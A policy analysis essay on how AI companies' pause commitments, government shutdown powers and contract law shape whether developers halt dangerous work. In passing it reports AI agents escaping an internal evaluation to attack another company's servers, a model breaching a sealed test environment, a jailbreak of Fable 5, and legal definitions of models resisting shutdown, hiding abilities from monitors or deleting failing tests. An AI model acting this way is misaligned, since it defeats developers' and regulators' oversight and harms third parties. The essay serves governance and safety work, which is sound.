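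A trigger based on an incident needs no pass mark, and a company can hardly deny that the incident happened. The risk is that the company defines "incident" so narrowly that the trigger applies only after serious harm. A company might be tempted to borrow the definition of "critical safety incident" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Under that definition, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The test log with the gap in the sealed-off environment would probably not qualify, so a pause commitment should cover the escape itself.

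One definition can determine when a commitment to pause applies. In version 3.4, Anthropic's duty to delay covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. For example, if effective computing power would normally grow 81-fold in two years, a doubled pace would produce that growth in one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. A model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger the duty to delay, although Anthropic promises other protections for that case.

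### Who decides and who is told

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no shares in the company. But if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. This makes the most convenient argument for going ahead harder to use than others, although the policy doesn't say who decides whether a case rests largely on it.

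OpenAI has moved towards requiring approval to continue. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. An internal advisory group "may" review them, so a decision could be made without the group seeing it.

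OpenAI aims to send urgent alerts within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The staff closest to the work should then pause it unless they can clear the alarm within another 30 minutes. If both limits hold, the pause comes at most an hour after the first sign of concern. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

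A rule like this is binding because development halts unless someone acts to prevent it. The usual way around it is for a senior manager to privately ask staff to continue. The commitment should therefore require anyone who overrides a pause to sign a written reason, which must reach the board within a day or so.

Outsiders can punish a breach only if they find out about it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed in public, it also promises an analysis within 30 days. Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, they went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld information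 from it that an independent researcher would consider important.

People learn about risks through these arrangements, but a commitment should also require the company to announce the halt and explain the reasons for it. Rivals and governments have little reason to act on a vague statement that safeguards were inadequate. If something specific frightened the company's engineers, other engineers need to see it. Publishing everything might show someone else how to build the same dangerous model, so the company could give the full evidence to a government body or outside evaluators and publish a summary.

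*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. If these evaluators are free to speak, they could greatly raise the chance that someone notices a broken promise.

### What stops and when it may start again

A promise to delay development "as needed" doesn't settle whether internal use continues or whether the company may train a slightly smaller model in the meantime. A commitment that lists the activities it covers is safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored more limited and secure code execution, assessed individual jobs before letting them resume, and moved safety and alignment work to secured systems first, according to Help Net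 Security. The same sequence would suit a written commitment. But a company could label whatever it wants to continue as "safety work", since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable.

Restart conditions are harder to write because nobody knows in advance what the problem will be. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Taken alone, this lets the company resume once it has described the safeguards in writing, although OpenAI elsewhere committed to having safeguards in place while it develops such models.

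The August 2026 halt had no fixed end. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that workloads would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. An open-ended condition keeps work from restarting just because a date has arrived. But if the requirements are private, outsiders can't tell whether the company met them before restarting.

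A workable clause would name the kind of evidence required to end the pause, such as a week of attempts by the company's strongest models to escape the repaired environment. Someone other than the team waiting to resume would judge that evidence. A review date is also useful, so that a needless halt doesn't drag on.

A company can satisfy such a condition without removing the dangerous ability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model that it built to find and exploit security flaws and that it rates Critical. A drafter who wants the ability itself to keep a model off the market has to write that into the clause.

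### The exception for rivals and Anthropic's reasons for it

Under its framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can verify it, while OpenAI itself judges whether the others are met.

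Anthropic's version 3.4 goes further by making the commitment depend on competitors. If the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained their risks, it will delay until it has contained its own as well as they have. In the likelier case, where a rival that has not contained its risks is close behind, the policy does not require a delay. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

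Anthropic (2026) said in the post announcing version 3.0 that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Version 3.4 gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. It argues that society's risk depends on all developers together. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also argued that lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid, so it now prefers to ask what argument a developer must make for safety.

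Critics can answer that the old promise had to hold up under competition, because a company with no close rival gives up little by stopping and hardly needs a promise to do it. Anthropic's remaining right to pause adds nothing to $B$, because a company can't break a promise to consider something. The argument also depends on rivals and governments ignoring a lone pause, but a leading developer that gave up billions and showed its evidence might well change what they do.

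In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi disputes the related claim that Anthropic must stay near the front to pull others towards better practices. thezvi argues that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, and that its race to build more powerful models also draws others into racing. Amodei concedes that a company that is behind can still influence others, though less powerfully.

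This disagreement depends partly on how much safety research needs the newest models. If the need is great, a pause harms society as well as the company, but Anthropic's argument is much weaker if much of the research can proceed on existing models. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company may tighten the policy again. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic promises in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the pace of research. Under version 3.4, though, roadmap goals are public targets rather than hard commitments.

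### How California enforces a company's own promise

SB 53 turns part of a company's policy into a legal duty. It covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model. The strictest duties fall on those that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law also forbids them from making materially false statements about that compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer breaks its framework, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

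A single penalty of that size barely affects the halting threshold. If the company is certain to pay it, $B$ rises by 1 and the threshold falls from 8% to 7.95%. Lowering the threshold to 5% would require an expected loss of 60. Repeated violations could cost more, and a court finding that the company had broken a safety promise would probably hurt it more than the fine would.

The law also lets the company decide what to promise. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it need not contain a promise to pause. A developer may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this could let a company weaken a clause as soon as it becomes inconvenient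 and publish the justification afterwards. Anthropic follows a stricter rule of its own and publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect.

Anthropic also addresses its SB 53 duties in separate documents from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy may not violate the framework that California enforces. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to both, but a broken promise isn't necessarily a false statement. Anyone relying on the law should check which document contains the pause clause.

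### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Legal penalties make a promise to pause more expensive without much changing its benefits, such as easier hiring and the goodwill of regulators, so some companies would probably promise less. This effect should be small for a $1 million penalty, but a penalty large enough to force a reluctant company to halt would also give it a strong reason to delete the clause beforehand.

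The timing of Anthropic's rewrite fits this account. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks later. But the company had been loosening the policy since October 2024, before the governor signed the law in September 2025. That first revision doubled the interval between tests after a review had found the company slightly late. It also changed one automatic trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, into a prompt for more testing. Nobody had threatened to fine Anthropic for these lapses, so measuring itself against a precise promise seems to have been enough to make it loosen the policy.

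Another explanation is that the pledge was about to become hard to keep. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds. This evidence is also only about timing, and Anthropic's stated reason, the behaviour of competitors, is compatible with either explanation.

OpenAI's rewrite offers even less support. In August 2026 the company said it was revising its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it announced strengthened its safeguards. By late November it had described new review procedures but had apparently not published a revised framework, so it was still unclear what would happen to its halt clause and its exception for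 rivals. No public evidence shows that SB 53 caused either company to promise less.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how policies changed at companies just above and just below the $500 million line, since only those above it must comply with a framework. They could also compare each company's legally binding framework with its voluntary policy. If the binding one is consistently vaguer about pausing, enforcement is probably part of the reason. A legislature worried about this could write a minimum pause clause into the law, so that a company couldn't escape the duty by promising less.

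### The people who would have to use the clause

Staff reactions can make a pause hurt a company more than the delay alone. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay whose writer claims to know almost nothing about the companies' internal governance, argues that a pause most affects the researchers who build the most capable models. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they can rally their colleagues, as OpenAI's staff did when its board fired Sam Altman. They can also leave for a rival that hasn't paused and take their knowledge with them. The company then falls behind, and a less careful rival may speed up. A company that foresees this has another reason never to pause.

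In the decision model, departures add to the cost of a voluntary halt. If 20 researchers leave and each departure costs $3 million, the cost rises from $160 million to $220 million and the threshold from 8% to 11%. If the company spends $15 million on paid leave and this halves the departures, the cost is $205 million and the threshold 10.25%. The spending is worthwhile, but it removes only a quarter of the cost that departures added. The essay also suggests giving staff early warning, perhaps through an internal betting market on the chance of a pause, and keeping a current plan for moving people to other work.

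Some readers of the essay thought the difficulty was smaller than it looks. They argued that software companies often move people between very different teams, and that those who run the servers or clean the data would carry on much as before. Only a fairly small number of researchers would need new projects, and many probably have ideas for safety research already. One suggestion was to give every employee a second role to take up in a pause. Another reader doubted that keeping experts off the market would work for long, because newcomers would learn the same skills and AI systems might eventually replace the experts. Preparing for a pause also costs money. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 include no such promise.

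Employees who own shares have a financial stake in whether the company halts. If a halt would lower the share price by 5% and a disaster would lower it by 50%, an employee who cares only about the value of their shares would prefer a halt once the danger is more than 10% likely to be real, however many shares they own. If they expect to sell half their shares before a disaster could happen, the disaster would cost them only 25% of their holding's value, and the threshold rises to 20%. The size of the holding matters for an employee who also cares about strangers, because a larger sum may outweigh that concern.

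One reader of the essay proposed paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another proposed buying back their shares. Either proposal would remove employees' losses from a halt, but also their financial stake in avoiding a disaster. Making staff hold their shares for longer would preserve that stake. A pause may not lower the share price, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its November delay. That is weak evidence about a halt over a real danger, since by Amodei's account no incident had prompted the delay. The shares were also volatile. Scripps News reported that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion in less than two weeks.

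A reputation for caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after a few candidates told them it was why they preferred Anthropic. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. Even sincere recruits may change their minds once they own shares and are working to finish a launch.

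A safety officer who can approve or refuse a model, but whose job depends on the chief executive, may refuse only in the clearest cases. Anthropic gives staff several channels for reporting breaches of its policy, promises to protect them from retaliation, and sends reports about the safety officer to at least one board member. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it prohibits retaliation against covered employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public. These protections help someone who reports that the company failed to halt, but they do less for an engineer who stops a training run because of a test that proves to be badly configured. A pause commitment should therefore also protect employees who raise honest false alarms from being penalized in pay and promotion decisions.

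Directors are less involved in the launch, but they depend on what management tells them. Anthropic's board hears about possible breaches of the policy every quarter, or promptly if an investigation confirms one that involves a material safety risk. A six-week training run could begin and end between two quarterly updates. For the board to have any part in a halt, the safety officer needs the right to convene it without the chief executive's permission, and the directors need to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them vote to stop.

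## Drafting a government power to order a stop

A company can't rewrite a public authority's order to stop, as it can its own promise to pause. The law authorizing the order must specify when officials may stop work, what work they may stop and how the stop ends. Each of these provisions also affects whether a developer halts before it is ordered to.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create such a power, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. The Secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity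 agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill covers a company only if it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a new company that raised billions and trained a model as powerful as any but sold nothing for a year, or a company that only publishes models for others to download. It is also unclear whether a half-trained model counts before it has used $100 million of computing power. CISA must update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could close some of these gaps by rule.

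The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds require no damage. They occur when a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides an ability or an action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, the last of these covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The Secretary can therefore order a stop before a model that misbehaves on its own has done any damage, but must wait until after great damage when criminals misuse one. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should keep officials from shutting down a model for something as minor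 as deleting a test.

Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to answer requests), cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. An order "may include" any of these actions, but the list doesn't mention training. A government lawyer could argue that "may include" leaves room for other actions, or that shutting down a model includes ending its training run. But a company under an order could keep training the model until a court told it to stop, so a drafter who worries about models escaping during training should add training to the list.

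After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tell users, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then verify. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime, and the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. It can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for restarting, so an official who is nervous about lifting an order can leave it in place by taking no action.

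The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law in general and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, couldn't pay the larger fine for long. One that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay it and keep the model running, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

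When setting a fine, the Secretary must consider the company's good-faith efforts and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. The bill also forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, and exempts companies' submissions from public records requests. But it doesn't protect a developer that stops first. A past event triggers the power to order a shutdown, and halting can't undo that event. The Secretary could therefore still order the shutdown of a model that its developer had already switched off, and the order could last much longer than the developer's halt.

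This undermines the incentive that a costly order should create. In the decision model, a 30% chance of an order costing 360 lowered the halting threshold from 8% to 3.7%, because the developer could avoid the order by halting. If the developer faces the same chance of the same order whether or not it halts, and the order replaces its own halt rather than adding to it, the threshold returns to 8%, however expensive the order is. A real Secretary would probably leave a company alone if it had already stopped, so the true effect lies between these two cases. One added sentence would remove the doubt: the Secretary may not issue an order while a developer that has reported the incident keeps the same work halted.

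### Whether the Hugging Face incident would have counted

Lieu introduced the bill about a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack might not have met the bill's definition of an incident.

OpenAI said that the attack happened "during an internal evaluation" that prompted models to attempt advanced break-ins. The bill excludes anything that occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the company could have claimed that exclusion. The Secretary could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left when they entered another company's servers. OpenAI could then have argued that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The two sides might also have disagreed about whether the agents pursued an unintended goal, since OpenAI wanted them to attack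 something, but not Hugging Face. An order would have taken effect immediately, before these disputes were resolved, but officials may not issue one if they expect to lose in court.

Deleting the exclusion would be a mistake, because developers would then risk an order whenever rigorous testing found something worrying, and they already have little incentive to test. A better fix is to end the exclusion at the point where a model interferes with a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to the test. With that change, the Hugging Face attack would count, but a worrying result inside a sealed environment wouldn't. The incident in the test log, where a model reached the open internet, would count only if the model also tampered with someone's system. For anything less, a duty to report is probably enough. The bill gives companies 15 days to report even a covered incident, which is a long time for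 officials not to know about an emergency.

### California's proposal and the bill before it

Two years earlier, California considered a shutdown law, Senate Bill 1047. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to build in the ability to shut it down. The bill's definition of a full shutdown expressly covered training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The bill passed both houses in 2024 despite fierce industry opposition. Critics feared it would stifle innovation and crush developers who publish their models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's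 *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, with an order to state agencies that revived parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order led to a November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose recommendations go further than SB 1047. One would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

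Under the proposal, officials could act before an incident occurred, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

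The proposal would also require developers to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers for stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *California Moves to Wrest the AI Stop Button from Companies* in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Independent testers would check regularly that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The developer would have the first responsibility to contain a problem, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer couldn't or wouldn't act. Companies would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if catastrophe looked imminent.

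Giving the developer the first chance to act adds an incentive that the federal bill lacks, because a company can avoid a state order by halting promptly. But a company can also say it is dealing with the problem while it continues the work. A statute could address this by letting officials order a stop if the developer hasn't halted the dangerous work within a set time, such as 24 hours after its report.

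"Imminent" is harder to defend, because a training run may be steadily producing a dangerous model without anyone being able to show that catastrophe is days away. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters. If the new power used the same definition, an odd test log would rarely meet it. The alternative ground, a serious risk of losing control, would matter more in practice, and it needs a definition that staff can apply to a log.

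Much of the evidence for an order would come from independent auditors. The report suggests that the state license them and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. An auditor that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason not to recommend shutting down that developer's model.

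The recommendations are not yet binding. California's legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Powers over release

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It does not have to wait until someone has been harmed. The Commission's AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and if a provider of one of the riskiest models offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

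This dialogue gives a developer a reason to act early, since a restriction it designs itself will usually be less burdensome than one the Commission imposes. The fine for ignoring a measure can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest fine in the American bill. However, a withdrawal, like any block on release, does not stop training or internal use.

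Anthropic proposed a similar government power in a June 2026 framework, which Quartz described. It asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. The rules would apply to models that took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train, if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded new developer that has no sales and so falls outside the Kill Switch Act. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

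Two of the four dangers that Anthropic lists, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development, can arise inside a company before any customer has the model. A power to stop deployment helps with these only if "deployment" includes use by the company's own staff, so a statute should say that it does.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The only stop order on record relied on a law that Congress passed for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government suspending access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the suspension included its own foreign employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers,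 and its other models stayed available.

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails, that it said gave users Mythos-level abilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral choice of reader, but the government made no technical case of its own in public.

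It didn't publish the order or name its legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security called this order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

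The suspension lasted 18 days. The government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise and block the reported technique. Anthropic said the classifier worked in over 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the whole remedy as a single safety filter. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expected the filter to flag more harmless requests for coding and debugging.

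The Commerce Department's letter didn't tell Anthropic what to fix, as a building inspector who stops work in a trench would tell a contractor, so Anthropic had to negotiate to learn what would end the stop. If the letter had named the technique and the test that a fix must pass, the same filter might have ended the stop sooner. Anthropic also had to agree to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

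Developers seem to have learned from the order to show their models to the government before launch. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic now promises federal officials early access for testing and is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI had a milder experience the same month, when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before the full launch. It complied, and none of its customers lost a model they were already using. A developer comparing the two cases would reasonably prefer to raise a problem before release.

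Developers, however, could draw the opposite lesson from the order and become more secretive. The damaging report came from another company, Amazon, which told the Washington Examiner that governments often seek its advice on potential security risks (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). Developers may now give outsiders less access, or make them promise to report findings to the developer first. They may also hesitate to publicize how dangerous their models could be. Anthropic, which received the order, had at first limited Mythos to a group of key partners because of its hacking abilities. There is no public evidence that any developer has become more secretive for this reason, and officials may instead have singled out Anthropic because of its quarrels with the administration.

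### Error and political misuse

Critics of an emergency power can cite the Fable order as an example of both kinds of abuse they fear. If Moussouris was right, officials stopped a widely used product over a minor finding. A needless stop also hurts people who depend on a model, including security staff who use it to find flaws in their own systems. Under the Kill Switch Act, such a mistake could last for weeks, because the company must obey while it appeals, and an appeal the Secretary doesn't answer counts as refused.

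A short expiry date works better than suspending every order during an appeal, which would let a company keep a truly dangerous model running until a court ruled. The order could take effect at once but lapse after ten days unless an independent panel had seen the technical evidence and confirmed it. Officials can also start with smaller measures. The federal bill requires the Secretary to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But these requirements apply to the rules that companies must prepare for, while an emergency order has to meet only the vaguer test of proportionality.

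The stronger objection is political. A governor or a president with the power to stop models could favour a friendly company by stopping its rival. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security noted that this history led some people to suspect the government of targeting Anthropic with the June order. There is no proof of that, but the suspicion is impossible to dispel when an order is secret and gives no reasons.

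Supporters can reply that the government stopped two models without such a statute, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent politicians from using the power. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox. Anthropic still favoured a power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A statute can require written findings and a report to the legislature, as the federal bill does for Congress, and give the decision to a body whose members the executive can't easily dismiss. A ballot measure that the California Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed would create an independent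 state commission to oversee frontier developers.

This reply works only if the new process replaces the old one. The Amazon finding would probably not have been a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, because researchers had found the weakness and nobody had shown that it caused harm. Officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 would have used export controls again. A drafter who wants the safeguards to matter should therefore provide that the government may stop an AI model for safety reasons only through the new process. National security officials will resist this, and a compromise might let them keep the older powers if they publish their reasons within a fixed time.

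### The choices that decide the incentive

Whether a developer waits for an order or halts on its own depends partly on how long the order lasts, how public it is and how freely the developer may restart. Suppose a developer loses 100 from the delay of a two-week voluntary halt, and losses rise in proportion to time. It then loses about 430 from the delay alone under a 60-day order. Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, so a developer has good reason to fear one, and this fear would encourage early halts if halting protected the developer from an order. But an ordered halt is easier to excuse to customers and shareholders.

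The effect of an order also depends on whether it binds rivals. The Fable order applied to one company, leaving competitors free to take its customers, although Anthropic said that other models had the same weakness. If 60 of the 100 in delay costs comes from losing business to rivals, an order that stops every developer whose models have the same flaw costs a developer 100 in total, including the exposure, compared with 160 for a lone voluntary halt. With a 30% chance of such an order, the threshold rises from 8% to 9.3%. The fairer order would make developers slightly more inclined to wait for it, but each order would remove more danger.

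The drafter can reverse this by letting the first developer to halt ask the agency to extend the stop to others with the same problem. If the agency always agreed, the voluntary halt would also cost 100, and the threshold would fall to 5%. But the agency would have to check that rivals share the problem, or a company that had fallen behind could report a minor flaw to stop everyone ahead of it.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the lost time. When the US government is the customer, a standard contract clause, FAR 52.242-15, covers this. The contracting officer can order the contractor to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if both agree. The contractor must keep its costs down during the stop. By the end of the period, the officer must either cancel the stop order or terminate the work. If the work resumes and the stop has made it slower or more expensive, the contractor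 can claim a later delivery date, a higher price or both, normally within 30 days after the stoppage ends. The fixed period forces the government to decide whether the work will continue, and having to pay for delays gives officials a reason not to stop work carelessly.

The same generosity could backfire in AI safety. If the state covered the 100 in delay costs only for ordered halts, an order would cost the developer just the 60 in exposure. With a 30% chance of an order, the threshold would rise to 10.1%, so developers would keep working and hope that the agency stepped in. If the state paid for voluntary halts on the same terms, the threshold would drop to 3%, but taxpayers would be compensating companies for building dangerous models, and a company already behind schedule could be paid to pause.

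The state could instead pay for a voluntary halt only when the alarm proves false. The threshold would then be about 3.2%, which is almost as low, and a company whose model was dangerous would receive nothing. This wouldn't save much money, since about 97 of every 100 halts at that threshold are false alarms. It would also give the company a financial reason to find that nothing was wrong, so someone else would have to make that finding before the state paid.

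## Protecting a developer that halts from contracts, investors and lawsuits

A state that won't compensate a developer for lost time can still make a halt cheaper by changing who may sue over it. Five groups can make a developer pay for halting, though some of their claims are much weaker than executives might fear.

| Who | Present law | Gap | Possible clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Can claim damages for late or missing service | No clear excuse for a halt that nobody ordered | Contract excuses a documented safety halt |
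| Suppliers | Can claim payment for reserved chips, used or idle | No right to postpone | Developer may defer part of its order |
| Investors | Can sue over misleading statements, rarely over the halt itself | Small | Company promises no dates and records the board's reasons |
| Injured people | Can sue over harm the model did | A halt can help to prove fault for later harm | Courts may not treat a halt as proof of fault |
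| Regulators | Can demand documents and seek penalties | No guaranteed credit for stopping | Courts reduce penalties for a developer that halted and reported |

### Customers and suppliers

Suppose the company with the odd test log has promised a bank a new model by 1 March and misses the date because of a two-week halt. Its lawyers would start with the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party when a listed event outside its control, such as a flood, a war or an act of government, prevents it from performing. New York courts read these lists narrowly and generally excuse a party only if the clause covers the event that stopped it. Few lists include a worrying test result, and the bank can argue that the company was free to carry on.

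If the contract doesn't cover a halt, the company can turn to the general law of excuse. Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, excuses a party if an event has made performance impracticable, the party wasn't at fault, and both sides signed on the assumption that the event wouldn't happen. Section 264 treats a government order that a party has to obey as an event that both sides assumed wouldn't happen. The company must still show that it wasn't at fault and that the order made performance impracticable.

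The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would have tested this, because Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, not just from foreign nationals. An American customer could have argued that the order didn't forbid serving Americans. Anthropic would then have had to show that it couldn't practically obey the order while still serving that customer.

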